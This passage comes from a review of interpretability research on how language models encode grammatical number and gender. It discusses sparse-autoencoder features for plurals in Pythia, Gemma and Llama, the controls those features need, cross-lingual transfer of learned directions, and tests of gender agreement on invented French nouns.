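Restricting the function to a linear one avoids this, but it assumes that the model encodes features linearly. If it doesn't, a linear swap could fail even though the model uses the feature. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better match. The same problem arose with large probes, which can learn the task themselves, and changing the model's output doesn't solve it. The results for English number are fairly safe from this objection because a single direction from an ordinary linear probe was enough to change the verb.

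## Breaking hidden states into sparse features

Probing and distributed alignment search both start from a feature the researcher has already chosen. To find a direction for number, for example, the researcher has to supply sentences labeled singular or plural. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches a model's hidden states for recurring directions without labels, so if one of those directions turns out to mark plural nouns, the category didn't come from the researcher's labels.

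### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder has two halves. An encoder turns a hidden state h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. A decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

z = TopK(W h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each position in the list is a feature, its value is the feature's strength, and the matching column of D is the feature's direction. Training makes the rebuilt hidden state as close as possible to the original:

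loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Another common design adds a penalty, λ Σ|zᵢ|, to the loss instead of fixing k, so every active feature adds to the loss. In both designs, strengths are normally zero or positive.

In this invented example, each hidden state has two numbers. The autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most two of them can be active at once.

| Word | Hidden state | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
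|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| dogs | (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| table | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| tables | (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

For *tables*, the decoder computes 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 3), which is the original hidden state. Two dimensions can represent three features because no word activates all three at once. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders with thousands of features for vectors of 512 numbers, and their TopK versions keep 32 features active at a time.

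### From a numbered feature to "plural"

Feature 3 obviously marks plurals in a table of four words, but an autoencoder with thousands of features doesn't come with names for them. Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaLens*, match features to grammar using minimal pairs. They built 50 sentences for each of 145 phenomena in English and Chinese, and made a second version of each sentence without the phenomenon. They then calculated two probabilities for each feature:

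- **Sufficiency:** if the feature is off, how often does adding the phenomenon switch it on?
- **Necessity:** if the feature is on, how often does removing the phenomenon switch it off?

A feature that responds only to *dogs* would have low sufficiency for "plural", because most plurals don't activate it. A feature that responds to every noun, singular or plural, would have low necessity. The harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity is high only if both are high.

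Researchers test whether the model uses a matched feature by changing the feature's strength. In the invented example, lowering feature 3 from 1 to 0 turns the hidden state of *tables* into that of *table*.

Single features can have weak effects. Jing and colleagues changed features in Llama 3.1 8B and had another language model judge whether the phenomenon became more or less prominent in the output. They didn't report a test for plural. For past tense, strengthening a matched feature succeeded in 12% of trials, compared with 4% for random features. Switching it off succeeded in 48% of trials, but random features reached 44%, so most of that success wasn't specific to the matched feature.

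### From plural noun to plural verb in Pythia 70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov traced English subject-verb agreement through the six layers of Pythia 70M. They trained autoencoders on the embeddings, on the output vectors for each word, and on what each attention step and small network adds to the hidden state. Their test sentences stop just before the verb and come in singular and plural versions:

- *The man/men in the park*
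- *The man/men that the dog sees*
- a longer version of the same structure, with 11 tokens
- *The man that the dog/dogs*, where the next verb agrees with the second noun

A feature had to pass two tests to count as important. Its strength had to separate singular from plural, with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.7 in either direction. Ignoring ties, that means one number has the higher value in at least 85% of all singular-plural comparisons. Then they swapped the feature's value between the two versions of a sentence and measured how far the model's preference for singular verbs, B, moved. For a plural sentence that receives the singular value, the effect is

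effect = (B after swap − B plural) / (B singular − B plural)

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model treats the plural sentence as if it were singular. The threshold was 0.2. B combines the odds for 367 verb pairs, because a feature that affects only *is* and *are* might have more to do with the progressive (*is walking*) than with number.

These are some of the main features they found:

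| Role | Feature | Where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 134, in the first layer's small network | The subject noun |
| Plural subject | 4007, in the third layer's attention | The word after the subject |
| Plural verb | 429, in the fifth layer's attention | The last word before the verb |
| Plural verb | 966, in the sixth layer's attention | The last word before the verb |

In *The man that the dogs*, the relevant noun, *dogs*, is the last word, so its number can affect the verb without attention. When other words come between the noun and the verb, the number travels by two routes, one of which leads directly from the subject to the last word before the verb. In *The men that the dog sees*, giving feature 134 its singular value at *men* closes 75% of the gap in feature 966 at *sees*. A single attention head in the last layer accounts for 56% of this link.

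The other route passes through the word after the subject, such as *that*. There, feature 4007 competes with a singular feature, and the outcome determines whether feature 429 becomes active. Even in the 11-token sentences, every important feature was at the subject, the word after it or the last word.

The second route also explains a common agreement error. When the main subject is plural, feature 429 appears on all the words that follow, including those that should be followed by a singular verb, as in *The boys that the mother*. Removing the feature from *mother* made the model favour singular verbs more.

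Researchers do not yet know what directs attention to the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained another autoencoder on the vectors that determine the attention weights. They removed its features one at a time, and 11.04% of these removals more than halved the link between noun and verb. Removing random directions did so in 11.62% of cases, so they abandoned this part of the analysis.

### Features that mark the plural but don't affect the verb

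Only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia 70M affect the verb. A probe could read number from any of the others, but the model doesn't use them for agreement, since swapping them barely changes the verb. Some may help with other choices, such as between *this* and *these*, which the experiment didn't measure.

A feature can affect the verb when researchers change it, even if the model doesn't normally use it that way. Feature 961 in the fifth layer's small network strongly promotes plural verbs when added to the last word of *The man that the dog sees*. But in unaltered sentences of this kind, its strength follows the number of *dog*, not *man*, so the model can't be relying on it for agreement with the main subject. Researchers therefore need to check a feature's ordinary values as well as intervene on it.

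### Is singular the default?

Almost all the noun features that affected the verb activated strongly on plural nouns and weakly on singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural and treat singular as the default. Linguists call this a privative system, as opposed to a binary one, in which singular would have its own mark.

They checked this on the embeddings of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, testing all 16,384 features for Gemma and all 32,768 for Llama. The table gives the number of important plural features and the effect of the strongest one, first when a plural noun gets its singular value and then the reverse:

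| Model | Sentence | Plural features | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | *The man/men in the park* | 8 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | *The man/men that the dog sees* | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | *The man that the dog/dogs* | 7 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | *The man/men in the park* | 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | *The man/men that the dog sees* | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | *The man that the dog/dogs* | 2 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
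| Llama 3.1 8B | *The man/men in the park* | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | *The man/men that the dog sees* | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | *The man that the dog/dogs* | 2 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The only important singular feature in these embeddings was in Llama, for the last type of sentence. Pythia also had some singular noun features for the 11-token sentences.

This is good evidence that all three models use plural features, but the lack of singular ones may come from the autoencoder. The four invented hidden states above show how. Suppose the decoder's constant is (1, 1) instead of zero, and feature 3 has the direction (−1, −1):

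- *tables* = (1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) = (1, 3)
- *table* = (1, 1) + 2 × (0, 1) + 1 × (−1, −1) = (0, 2)

Feature 3 now marks singulars, plural is the default, and the reconstruction is still perfect. The same hidden states are compatible with either description.

When singular nouns are more common, training a sparse autoencoder favors a plural feature over a singular one. If 70 of 100 nouns are singular, a singular feature has to be active 70 times and a plural feature only 30 times. With a penalty on active features, the plural feature is penalized less. With TopK, it more often leaves room for another feature. Since singular nouns are more common in English, an autoencoder could easily end up with plural features even if the model encodes singular and plural symmetrically.

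Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that this is a general problem. Without negative strengths, an autoencoder either splits a two-way contrast into two features or drops one side. Their version allows negative strengths, and one of its features is positive for *man* and negative for *woman*. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that AbsTopK reconstructed real hidden states less accurately than ordinary TopK, so it isn't clearly a better autoencoder overall, but it would be a useful check here.

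Solinsky and Pakhomov know that their autoencoders tend to avoid negative values, but they take the resulting plural features as a sign that singular is unmarked. A more direct test would use words without number, such as *quickly*. If singular is the default, singular nouns should have about the same position along the number direction as these words. If the model marks both numbers, the words without number should fall between singular and plural nouns.

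The unequal effects of the swaps don't settle the question either. The two swaps change the feature by the same amount in opposite directions, so if the model has one plural mark that is either present or absent, adding it should work as well as removing it. In Pythia, the difference looks more like a threshold effect. For *The man/men that the dog sees*, the separate effects of removing each of the eight features add up to 3.60, but the effects of adding them total only 0.79, as expected if a plural verb requires most of the features together. That can't explain Gemma's result for *The man/men in the park*, where only one feature passed the cutoff. In Llama, the strongest feature has a larger effect when added than when removed.

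The verb features are better evidence for a singular default. The most important mechanism in Pythia was a feature that promotes singular verbs unless a plural noun suppresses it. This default may reflect how often singular verbs occur in the model's training text. Solinsky and Pakhomov didn't investigate what switches the feature on, but they suggest that the asymmetry between singular and plural probably comes from the input, which fits a frequency explanation.

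### One plural feature or eight?

Pythia's plural features differ by topic. One responds most strongly to people (*teachers*, *farmers*, *women*), another to objects (*lamps*, *trucks*, *wires*), and a third to art, religion and communication (*poems*, *churches*, *emails*). Pythia could therefore have several narrower plural categories instead of one abstract one.

The autoencoder could also have created the division. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how a general feature can stay inactive when a more specific one is active, and reproduces this in artificial data where the true features are known. An autoencoder that learns a single feature for "plural people" can represent *teachers* with one active feature instead of two. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features that belong together, because several pairs behaved almost identically.

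Gemma and Llama each had one plural feature that dominated in all three types of sentence. Their autoencoders had more features than Pythia's, which would normally encourage the plural to split into more features, so the larger models may represent the plural in a more unified way. But this comparison involves only three models.

### Gender units in a recurrent network

There is much less work of this kind on grammatical gender. The most detailed result comes from recurrent networks, an older type than transformers, and doesn't involve an autoencoder. Recurrent networks read one word at a time and update a fixed set of internal values, or units. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, trained eight of them on French Wikipedia, each with 1,300 units.

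Switching off one unit at a time and testing agreement in sentences such as *la robe est bleue* ("the dress is blue") and *la robe est tombée* ("the dress fell") showed that only one to five units per network were critical. In some sentences with a second noun of the other gender, removing one of these units lowered performance by more than 40%. The same units mattered for adjectives and participles, which is some evidence of a shared gender category.

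The example nouns are inanimate, so a person's sex can't explain the result. In one network, a unit mattered specifically for the gender of plural nouns. The plural article *les* is the same for both genders, so in *les robes sont bleues* the network has to get the gender from the noun itself. This unit is therefore better evidence that the network has learned the gender of nouns than a unit that works only after *la* or *le*.

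Removing gender units harmed feminine agreement much more than masculine agreement. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is a default, encoded more diffusely in the network. But if a unit encodes both genders equally, and the network outputs the more common masculine form whenever it lacks gender information, removing the unit would harm only feminine agreement. Swapping the unit's value between masculine and feminine sentences would be a better test, because if the unit encodes both genders, the swap should also turn masculine agreement into feminine.

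In transformers, Brinkmann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the multilingual gender and number features mentioned earlier. Other results are less specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) includes a Russian feature that a language model described as marking endings for case, number, gender and tense, but the tokens listed for it include the beginning of the name *Alexander*. The paper lists the same tokens for another feature, whose description adds prepositions and conjunctions. Such descriptions are too vague to show that a model has separate features for gender or case.

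### Untrained models

Sparse autoencoders also find easily described features in untrained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights and to their trained versions. A language model described each feature, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In the larger models, the descriptions predicted this about equally well for random and trained versions. The gap was wider in small models such as Pythia 70M.

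As with the high probe scores on untrained models, the cause is probably that each token still has its own vector. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tend to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in the trained models become less tied to particular tokens in higher layers. Counting the different tokens a feature responds to is therefore a useful check.

Pythia's plural features do well on this check. *Lamps* and *trucks* are separate tokens that don't show their shared -s to the model, so random embeddings would give them unrelated vectors. A feature that responds to dozens of such plurals must reflect something the model learned. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained autoencoders on an untrained Pythia 70M. These reconstructed its hidden states about as well as the autoencoders for the trained model reconstructed theirs, so good reconstruction is not evidence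 of learned grammar. Completing the control would require searching the untrained model for plural features with the same test.

Changing the output is stronger evidence, but it doesn't prove that the autoencoder found the model's own units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept part of each autoencoder random or close to its random starting values. These versions scored 0.73 on targeted edits to a model, compared with 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will by chance point partly towards the property of interest. Repeating the verb experiment with partly random autoencoders would show how much the learned features add.

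### Repeated training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than those trained with a penalty on active features. Some features that appeared in only one run were still easy to describe, so a feature that is easy to describe may not appear in another run.

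The disagreement may matter less than it appears from these percentages. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. Features that recurred in nearly every run carried most of the information needed to predict the next word. Those that almost never recurred had little effect, and many responded to fragments of words. Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the hidden state in each run, but each autoencoder divided it up differently.

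The features with the largest effects aren't always stable across training runs, however. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in another run. A few extremely large values dominate GPT-2's hidden states, and each autoencoder reconstructs them with a different set of features. In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoders raised the share of top features that recurred to between 73% and 99.5%. Gemma 2 2B had little of this problem to begin with.

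The best control for Pythia's plural features would be to retrain the autoencoders several times, match the features between runs, and repeat the swaps with the matched features. Solinsky and Pakhomov don't report doing this. Plural features were found in three different models, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run, and the CausalGym experiments had already changed verb number in Pythia models with directions learned from labels. There is no similar evidence for the division into eight features, and another run could well produce a different number.

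## Do languages share the same internal features?

A feature that looks like "plural" in English sentences may only be a set of links between English words. Testing it in another language is one way to check. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, used English sentences to find a direction for the subject's number in Google's Gemma 2B. When they changed the model's hidden states for Spanish sentences along that direction, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. A link between *men* and *are* can't explain this, because neither word occurs in *los hombres son*.

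Transfer between languages is therefore evidence of abstraction, but at least four other things could produce it.

The first is shared vocabulary. A multilingual model has one list of tokens for all its languages, so *Maria* can be the same token in Italian and German. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained bilingual models with varying amounts of overlap between the two vocabularies. The models' embeddings captured similarities in meaning between words of the two languages when there was any overlap, but much more weakly when there was none.

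Translation could also explain the transfer. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) describes translating a word by subtracting a vector for the source language from mBERT's hidden state, adding one for the target language, and looking up the closest word. If *men* and *hombres* have similar hidden states apart from the language, a direction learned from *man* and *men* could transfer to Spanish even if it concerned only the meaning of that one noun.

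Researchers also tend to translate one set of sentence templates into every language. The subject then always comes first, followed by similar words, and a direction might depend on that arrangement.

A model trained mostly on English may process other languages in partly English terms. *I play of the cello* (2026) reviews evidence that internal representations lean towards English and that some multilingual models prefer English word order even in languages with free word order. Transfer from English to Spanish might mean only that the model treats Spanish subjects like English ones. This is a greater concern for number than for grammatical gender, because English marks number but has no gender system that would make German *Gabel* ("fork") feminine.

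### Overlapping neurons

In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) used intrinsic probing to look for shared features. For each grammatical feature in each of 43 languages, they found the 50 most informative dimensions in a model's last layer, then counted how many of these each pair of languages shared. On average, a pair shared about 10 of the 50. Two random sets of 50 from mBERT's 768 dimensions would share about three.

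This is the percentage of language pairs with a statistically significant overlap:

| | Pairs compared | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa Base | XLM-RoBERTa Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |

Stańczak and colleagues suggest that features with more values are harder to align, which would explain the low figures for case. Closely related languages overlapped more, as did languages with more training text.

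However, two languages can use the same dimensions in different ways. If the plural direction were (1, 1) in one language and (1, −1) in another, the overlap would be complete, but the directions would be at right angles and a probe for one would fail on the other. The overlaps also come from probes, which don't show whether a model uses those dimensions. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) measured the effects of individual neurons and found that left-to-right models use some of the same neurons for agreement in different languages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 57 languages and found that the more similar two languages are in structure, the more units they share for subject-verb agreement.

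### Gender probes across seven languages

In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) trained linear probes to predict the gender of nouns in one language from mBERT's hidden states, then tested the probes on nouns in another. Arabic, Italian and Beja (a Cushitic language) have masculine and feminine genders. German, Greek and Russian add neuter, and Danish has common and neuter.

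Schröter and Basirat's measure, usable information, resembles mutual information. It is the uncertainty about gender in the target language minus the average loss of the source language's probe. In the German data, 37% of nouns are masculine, 41% feminine and 22% neuter, so the uncertainty is 1.54 bits. A probe with an average loss of 1.2 bits on German nouns therefore provides 0.34 bits of usable information. They set negative results to zero.

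Arabic and Italian were the most useful source languages. Arabic transferred best to Italian, although they belong to different families. Danish transferred poorly to every other language, including German, its closest relative in the study. Schröter and Basirat conclude that similar gender categories matter more for transfer than common ancestry.

The measure is biased towards this conclusion. A probe trained on Danish has learned only the labels "common" and "neuter", so it can't correctly label any Italian noun, however mBERT represents Danish gender. Languages with the same labels are a better comparison, and there the results are mixed. Transfer from Arabic to Italian supports the conclusion, but transfer from Greek to Russian was close to zero, even though both languages are Indo-European and have the same three genders. Schröter and Basirat attribute this to differences in how the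 two languages inflect nouns and to irregularities in Russian.

Another result is hard to believe as it stands. Averaged over mBERT's layers, the Italian probe provided more information about German gender than the German probe did, even though Italian has no neuter. This could be because the loss was weighted by the gender frequencies of the source language, and the frequency of neuter in Italian is zero. If German neuter nouns therefore had zero weight, the Italian probe only had to distinguish masculine from feminine. A probe that gave those two equal probability would have a loss of 1 bit per noun. Subtracting that from 1.54 bits would give 0.54 bits of information, even though the probe had learned nothing about gender.

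Beja is an interesting test because mBERT's training text contains no Beja. Probes trained on Arabic still transferred to it fairly well, and those trained on Italian did next best. Schröter and Basirat think shared spelling is an unlikely reason, but they mention that Beja has loanwords from Arabic. The result also rests on only about 56 test nouns, a tenth of the 555 Beja nouns they had.

Usable information about gender was highest in layers 9 to 11, which the researchers take as a sign that meaning contributes more to gender than word form does. But those layers also add more context from the surrounding words, so if mBERT represents Italian *la* and German *die* similarly, a probe trained on one language could work on the other by detecting the article. The treebank nouns also include words for people, so some of the transfer may come from the sex of the people those nouns describe.

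### Sparse features in Llama and Aya

Brinkmann and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for shared features in two left-to-right models, Llama 3 8B (whose training text is more than 90% English) and Aya 23 8B (which was built for 23 languages). For each language and each value of a grammatical feature, such as "plural" or "past", they trained a linear probe on the sum of a sentence's hidden states at layer 16. They then estimated how much each sparse feature affected the probe and kept the 32 with the largest effects.

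For some grammatical properties, different languages shared up to half of the features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with gender. The amount of overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, so a balanced mix of training languages doesn't seem necessary for features to be shared. Some features for accusative case also had effects in several languages. There is little other evidence about case in newer models.

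Next, they switched off every feature that was influential in at least two languages, and the probes' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%. Switching off only the most multilingual quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so a small group of widely shared features accounts for most of the effect. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the result as near chance.

Like Li and Subramani's edits, this experiment tests the probes, not Llama's predictions. The researchers chose the features because they affected the probes, so removing them unsurprisingly harmed the probes. The result is still good evidence that probes for different languages rely on the same features.

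The autoencoders may also exaggerate how much the languages share. Their training text was mostly English, so they were unlikely to learn a feature that occurs only in Turkish. If Llama had a separate Turkish plural direction, such an autoencoder might approximate it with features learned from English. The reconstructions were less accurate for Turkish, preserving 85% of the original hidden states' benefit for next-word prediction, compared with 93% for English. Training the autoencoders on equal amounts of text in each language would help test this.

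#### Changing the translations

Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the models' output in a separate experiment. While a model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set one hand-picked feature for tense, number or gender to a multiple of its highest normal value. They then gave the finished translation back to the unaltered model and checked whether the probe's label had changed.

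A single feature was often enough to change the translation as intended, and other grammatical properties rarely changed with it. For some properties, though, one feature was often not enough. The researchers had to adjust the strength for each language and property, and some outputs became nonsense. Features with a large effect on the probes did not always have a large effect on the output.

The translations are evidence that at least some shared features can influence what a model writes. They are weaker evidence that the model normally relies on these features, because the features were set to values that do not occur in ordinary text. Switching off the shared features and measuring agreement errors in each language would test this reliance more directly. The gender sentences pair personal names with pronouns, so, like CausalGym's, they concern a person's sex.

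*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed features through the training of BLOOM, another multilingual model. Early in training, BLOOM had separate features for some grammatical roles in English and other languages, and these later merged. One of the shared features represented the concept "boss", a common noun in the test sentences. A feature can therefore be shared across languages because it represents a word's meaning rather than its grammar.

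### Directions from one language applied to another

The most thorough test comes from Boguraev and colleagues. They used distributed alignment search to learn each direction in one language, then swapped along it in other languages without further training. The models were mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), Tiny Aya (3.4 billion), and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The study covered fifteen languages in all, with twelve for number and thirteen for gender:

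| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Number, English | *The man near the cabinet **is*** | *The men near the cabinet **are*** |
| Number, Italian | *L'uomo vicino alla tavola **è*** | *Gli uomini vicino alla tavola **sono*** |
| Gender, English | *James lied because **he*** | *Mary lied because **she*** |
| Gender, Italian | *Mario rise perché **lui*** | *Maria rise perché **lei*** |

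A third task used questions such as *I know what she saw*, which depend on neither feature. Before training any directions, Boguraev and colleagues checked that the models could do the tasks. Accuracy was at least 90% on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and task, and below 80% on only one.

They trained a direction at every layer and at three positions in each sentence, which for number were the subject, the preposition and the second noun. They tested each direction on 100 new sentence pairs and measured how much the swap changed the odds between the two answers.

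Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than the two main controls for every task, position and model. One was CausalGym's control with the answers *dog* and *give*, translated into each language. The other applied a direction to a different task, such as a number direction to *he* and *she*.

This is strong evidence that the models can use one direction for number in several languages. It goes beyond the probes of Papadimitriou and colleagues, which classified subjects and objects across languages but did not change any predictions.

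### Less transfer between less similar languages

Directions transferred better between languages with similar syntax. Boguraev and colleagues measured the difference between two languages from a database of syntactic properties, then fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual languages and models. The table gives the change in the effect of a swap for each standard deviation of additional distance:

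| Task | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | −0.58 (subject) | −0.56 (preposition) | −0.43 (second noun) |
| Gender | −0.46 (name) | −0.32 (verb) | −0.50 (*because*) |

The effects are logarithmic, as in CausalGym, so a coefficient of −0.5 means that the factor by which the swap multiplies the odds is about 0.6 times as large. All six coefficients are statistically significant. Family membership predicted transfer less reliably, since transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer overall only at some positions and in some models.

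Weaker transfer between more distant languages is doubtful evidence against translation. Boguraev and colleagues count it as evidence because they assume that a direction that merely followed translations would work equally well in every language. But in their data, languages with similar syntax also shared more tokens and more related words. If shared tokens help a model align the meanings of words, as Kallini and colleagues found, then translation-based transfer would probably weaken with distance too. Boguraev and colleagues studied too few languages to separate the effects of syntax, shared tokens and related words.

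Shared vocabulary can't fully explain the transfer, because transfer between languages with different scripts also exceeded the controls. But shared words could help on the gender task, where *Maria* is among the names in German, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) gives another reason to be careful about the effect of distance between languages. Rahbar trained probes in 17 languages to tell correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement in the multilingual model XGLM 1.7B. The probes transferred less well between more distant languages, with a correlation of −0.66. However, the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages in the sample, did no better than chance even in their own languages. Without these four, the correlation was −0.47. Some of the apparent effect of distance may therefore come from these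 failed probes, although dropping the four languages also narrows the range of distances, which would weaken the correlation anyway.

Rahbar then added each language's direction to hidden states in the other languages. On average, this raised the odds of the correct sentence about 17 times as much as random directions did, but the effect had no reliable relation to distance. Each language appears in 32 of the 272 ordered pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. A test of the relation that accounted for this gave p = 0.155, while one that treated the pairs as independent gave p = 0.0006.

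Both problems are less likely to affect the analysis by Boguraev and colleagues. Their models did well on nearly all the tasks, and their statistical model controlled for how well each language generally transfers to and from others. Rahbar's directions also separate correct from incorrect agreement, not singular from plural. The link with distance is fairly convincing for these number and pronoun tasks, but it may not hold for grammatical features in general.

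### New verbs, the same nouns

The number directions were trained on *is* and *are* or their equivalents in other languages, so they might only promote those verbs. Boguraev and colleagues tested this by keeping the sentence beginnings and changing the answers to *has* and *have* or their equivalents, such as Spanish *tiene* and *tienen*. Transfer for number still beat both controls at every position in all four models.

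The directions therefore carry information that applies to more than one verb. This rules out the narrowest explanation based on translation, that the directions only promote *are*, *son* and *sono*. But the subjects still come from the same templates. *Men*, *hombres* and *uomini* all refer to several men, so the directions could represent the meaning "more than one" rather than grammatical number.

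Nouns whose number changes in translation would help test what a direction learned from one language represents in another. For one pair of scissors, English uses a plural noun (*the scissors are*) and German uses a singular one (*die Schere ist*). *Schere* should fall on the singular side of a direction learned from English if that direction represents grammatical number, and on the plural side if it follows the English translation.

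Boguraev and colleagues did not test the gender directions with new answers because they found no alternative to *he* and *she* that worked across languages. The directions might promote *she* and its translations without affecting other words that agree in gender, such as adjectives.

The task also has the same limit as CausalGym's names and pronouns, because *James* and *Mary* differ in sex, not in grammatical gender. Chinese, Japanese and Korean are among the thirteen languages, although none of the three has grammatical gender. The Chinese sentences use titles equivalent to "Mr" and "Mrs". A model could pass the whole test by representing a person's sex, without any category that includes feminine nouns for objects.

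Testing grammatical gender would require nouns for things, preferably ones with opposite genders in the two languages. "Tower" is feminine in Spanish (*torre*) and masculine in German (*Turm*), and "bridge" is the reverse (*puente* and *Brücke*). In German, *Der Turm ist alt, aber* ("The tower is old, but") can continue with *er*, and the same sentence about *die Brücke* with *sie*. Suppose researchers learned a gender direction from other Spanish nouns for things, then replaced *Turm*'s value along that direction with *Brücke*'s. If Spanish and German share a gender category, *sie* should become more probable. If the direction tracks the gender of each noun's Spanish translation, the swap should favour *er*, because *puente* is masculine.

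### Is the shared language English?

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether the representations that languages share come from English. During translation, a model's intermediate states often correspond to English words before later layers switch to the target language. But other research found that shared representations depend little on the mix of languages in the training text, which suggests that English isn't their only source.

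Boguraev and colleagues tested whether the languages with the most training text in mGPT supplied the common features. If they did, those languages should show the strongest transfer to and from other languages. For number, a language's transfer correlated only weakly with its amount of training text (0.23) and more strongly with its similarity to the other languages (0.59). For the pronoun task, both correlations were high, at 0.72 and 0.85. None of these figures is precise, because each task covered at most thirteen languages, and the dominant languages could have influenced the pronoun result.

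Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared the attention heads that matter for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, using six models from five families. They gave each model a prompt such as "Conjugation of the verb *speak* in present tense: she" and replaced the output of one head at a time with its output for another pronoun. In the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the same heads tended to restore the correct ending.

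English was less similar to these languages overall, but it became more similar in the third person singular, the only form in which most English verbs show agreement. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends on whether a language needs the same grammatical operation. That is hard to reconcile with a mechanism copied from English. The common prompt can't explain the difference either, because it was also used for the languages without agreement.

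The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The verb stays the same when *I speak* becomes *we speak*, so no head has a changed ending to restore. The measured effects may then be mostly noise, which would make English look different from Spanish even if both used the same heads when agreement was needed. The similarity among the 24 languages with agreement is better evidence, but it comes from prompts in which the model is explicitly asked for a verb form, and ordinary sentences might involve other heads.

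## Does the feature carry over to new nouns and across shared word forms?

In the experiments on transfer between languages, all the nouns had appeared in the models' training data, so the transfer could have depended on stored facts about particular words such as *men* and *hombres*. Testing a model on a noun it has never seen rules this out. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko taught children the invented word *wug*. They could form the plural *wugs* without having heard it, so they must have known something about plurals in general.

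Researchers can test this for gender by giving a model one cue to a new noun's gender and checking the other word forms that depend on it. A French speaker who hears the invented noun *rachire* in *la rachire* knows that a green one is *verte*, that a broken one is *brisée*, and that "on which" is *sur laquelle*. A model with a single gender category should predict all these forms from the article, whereas a model that only stores links between pairs of words would have learned only that *rachire* can follow *la*.

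### Learning a French noun from one sentence

Sukumaran and colleagues ran this test on the small French transformer described earlier and on a recurrent network. They trained both on 80 million words of French Wikipedia, about as many words as they estimate a child hears by age 10 to 12. Both models treat each word as a single token, so their input doesn't show that *verte* and *brisée* share an ending.

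They made each new noun by averaging the embeddings of a feminine noun and a masculine one with a similar meaning, for example *bague* ("ring") and *bracelet*:

x(new noun) = 0.5 x(*bague*) + 0.5 x(*bracelet*)

The resulting noun means roughly "a piece of jewellery" and has no clear gender. Sukumaran and colleagues made 20 such nouns and gave the models one to ten example sentences for each. A single training step then updated only the embeddings, so the models had to rely on what they had already learned about agreement.

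The table gives the recurrent network's accuracy after one example, in percent. When the example contained an adjective or participle, the article was always *l'*, which doesn't show gender.

| Example shows | Test asks for | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article (*le* or *la*) | Adjective (*vert* or *verte*) | 96.5 | 82.4 |
| Article | Participle (*fixé* or *fixée*) | 97.5 | 90.6 |
| Adjective | Relative pronoun (*lequel* or *laquelle*) | 94.9 | 94.3 |
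| Participle | Relative pronoun | 92.5 | 95.6 |

The network averaged 96.4% on familiar nouns, so after a single sentence it handled most new nouns nearly as well. The transformer learned more slowly, which Sukumaran and colleagues attribute to the size of the training step. After five examples with an article, it reached 98.0% for masculine nouns and 88.6% for feminine nouns. After five examples with an adjective or participle, it averaged about 94% on relative pronouns. Its average on familiar nouns across all the tests was 91.6%.

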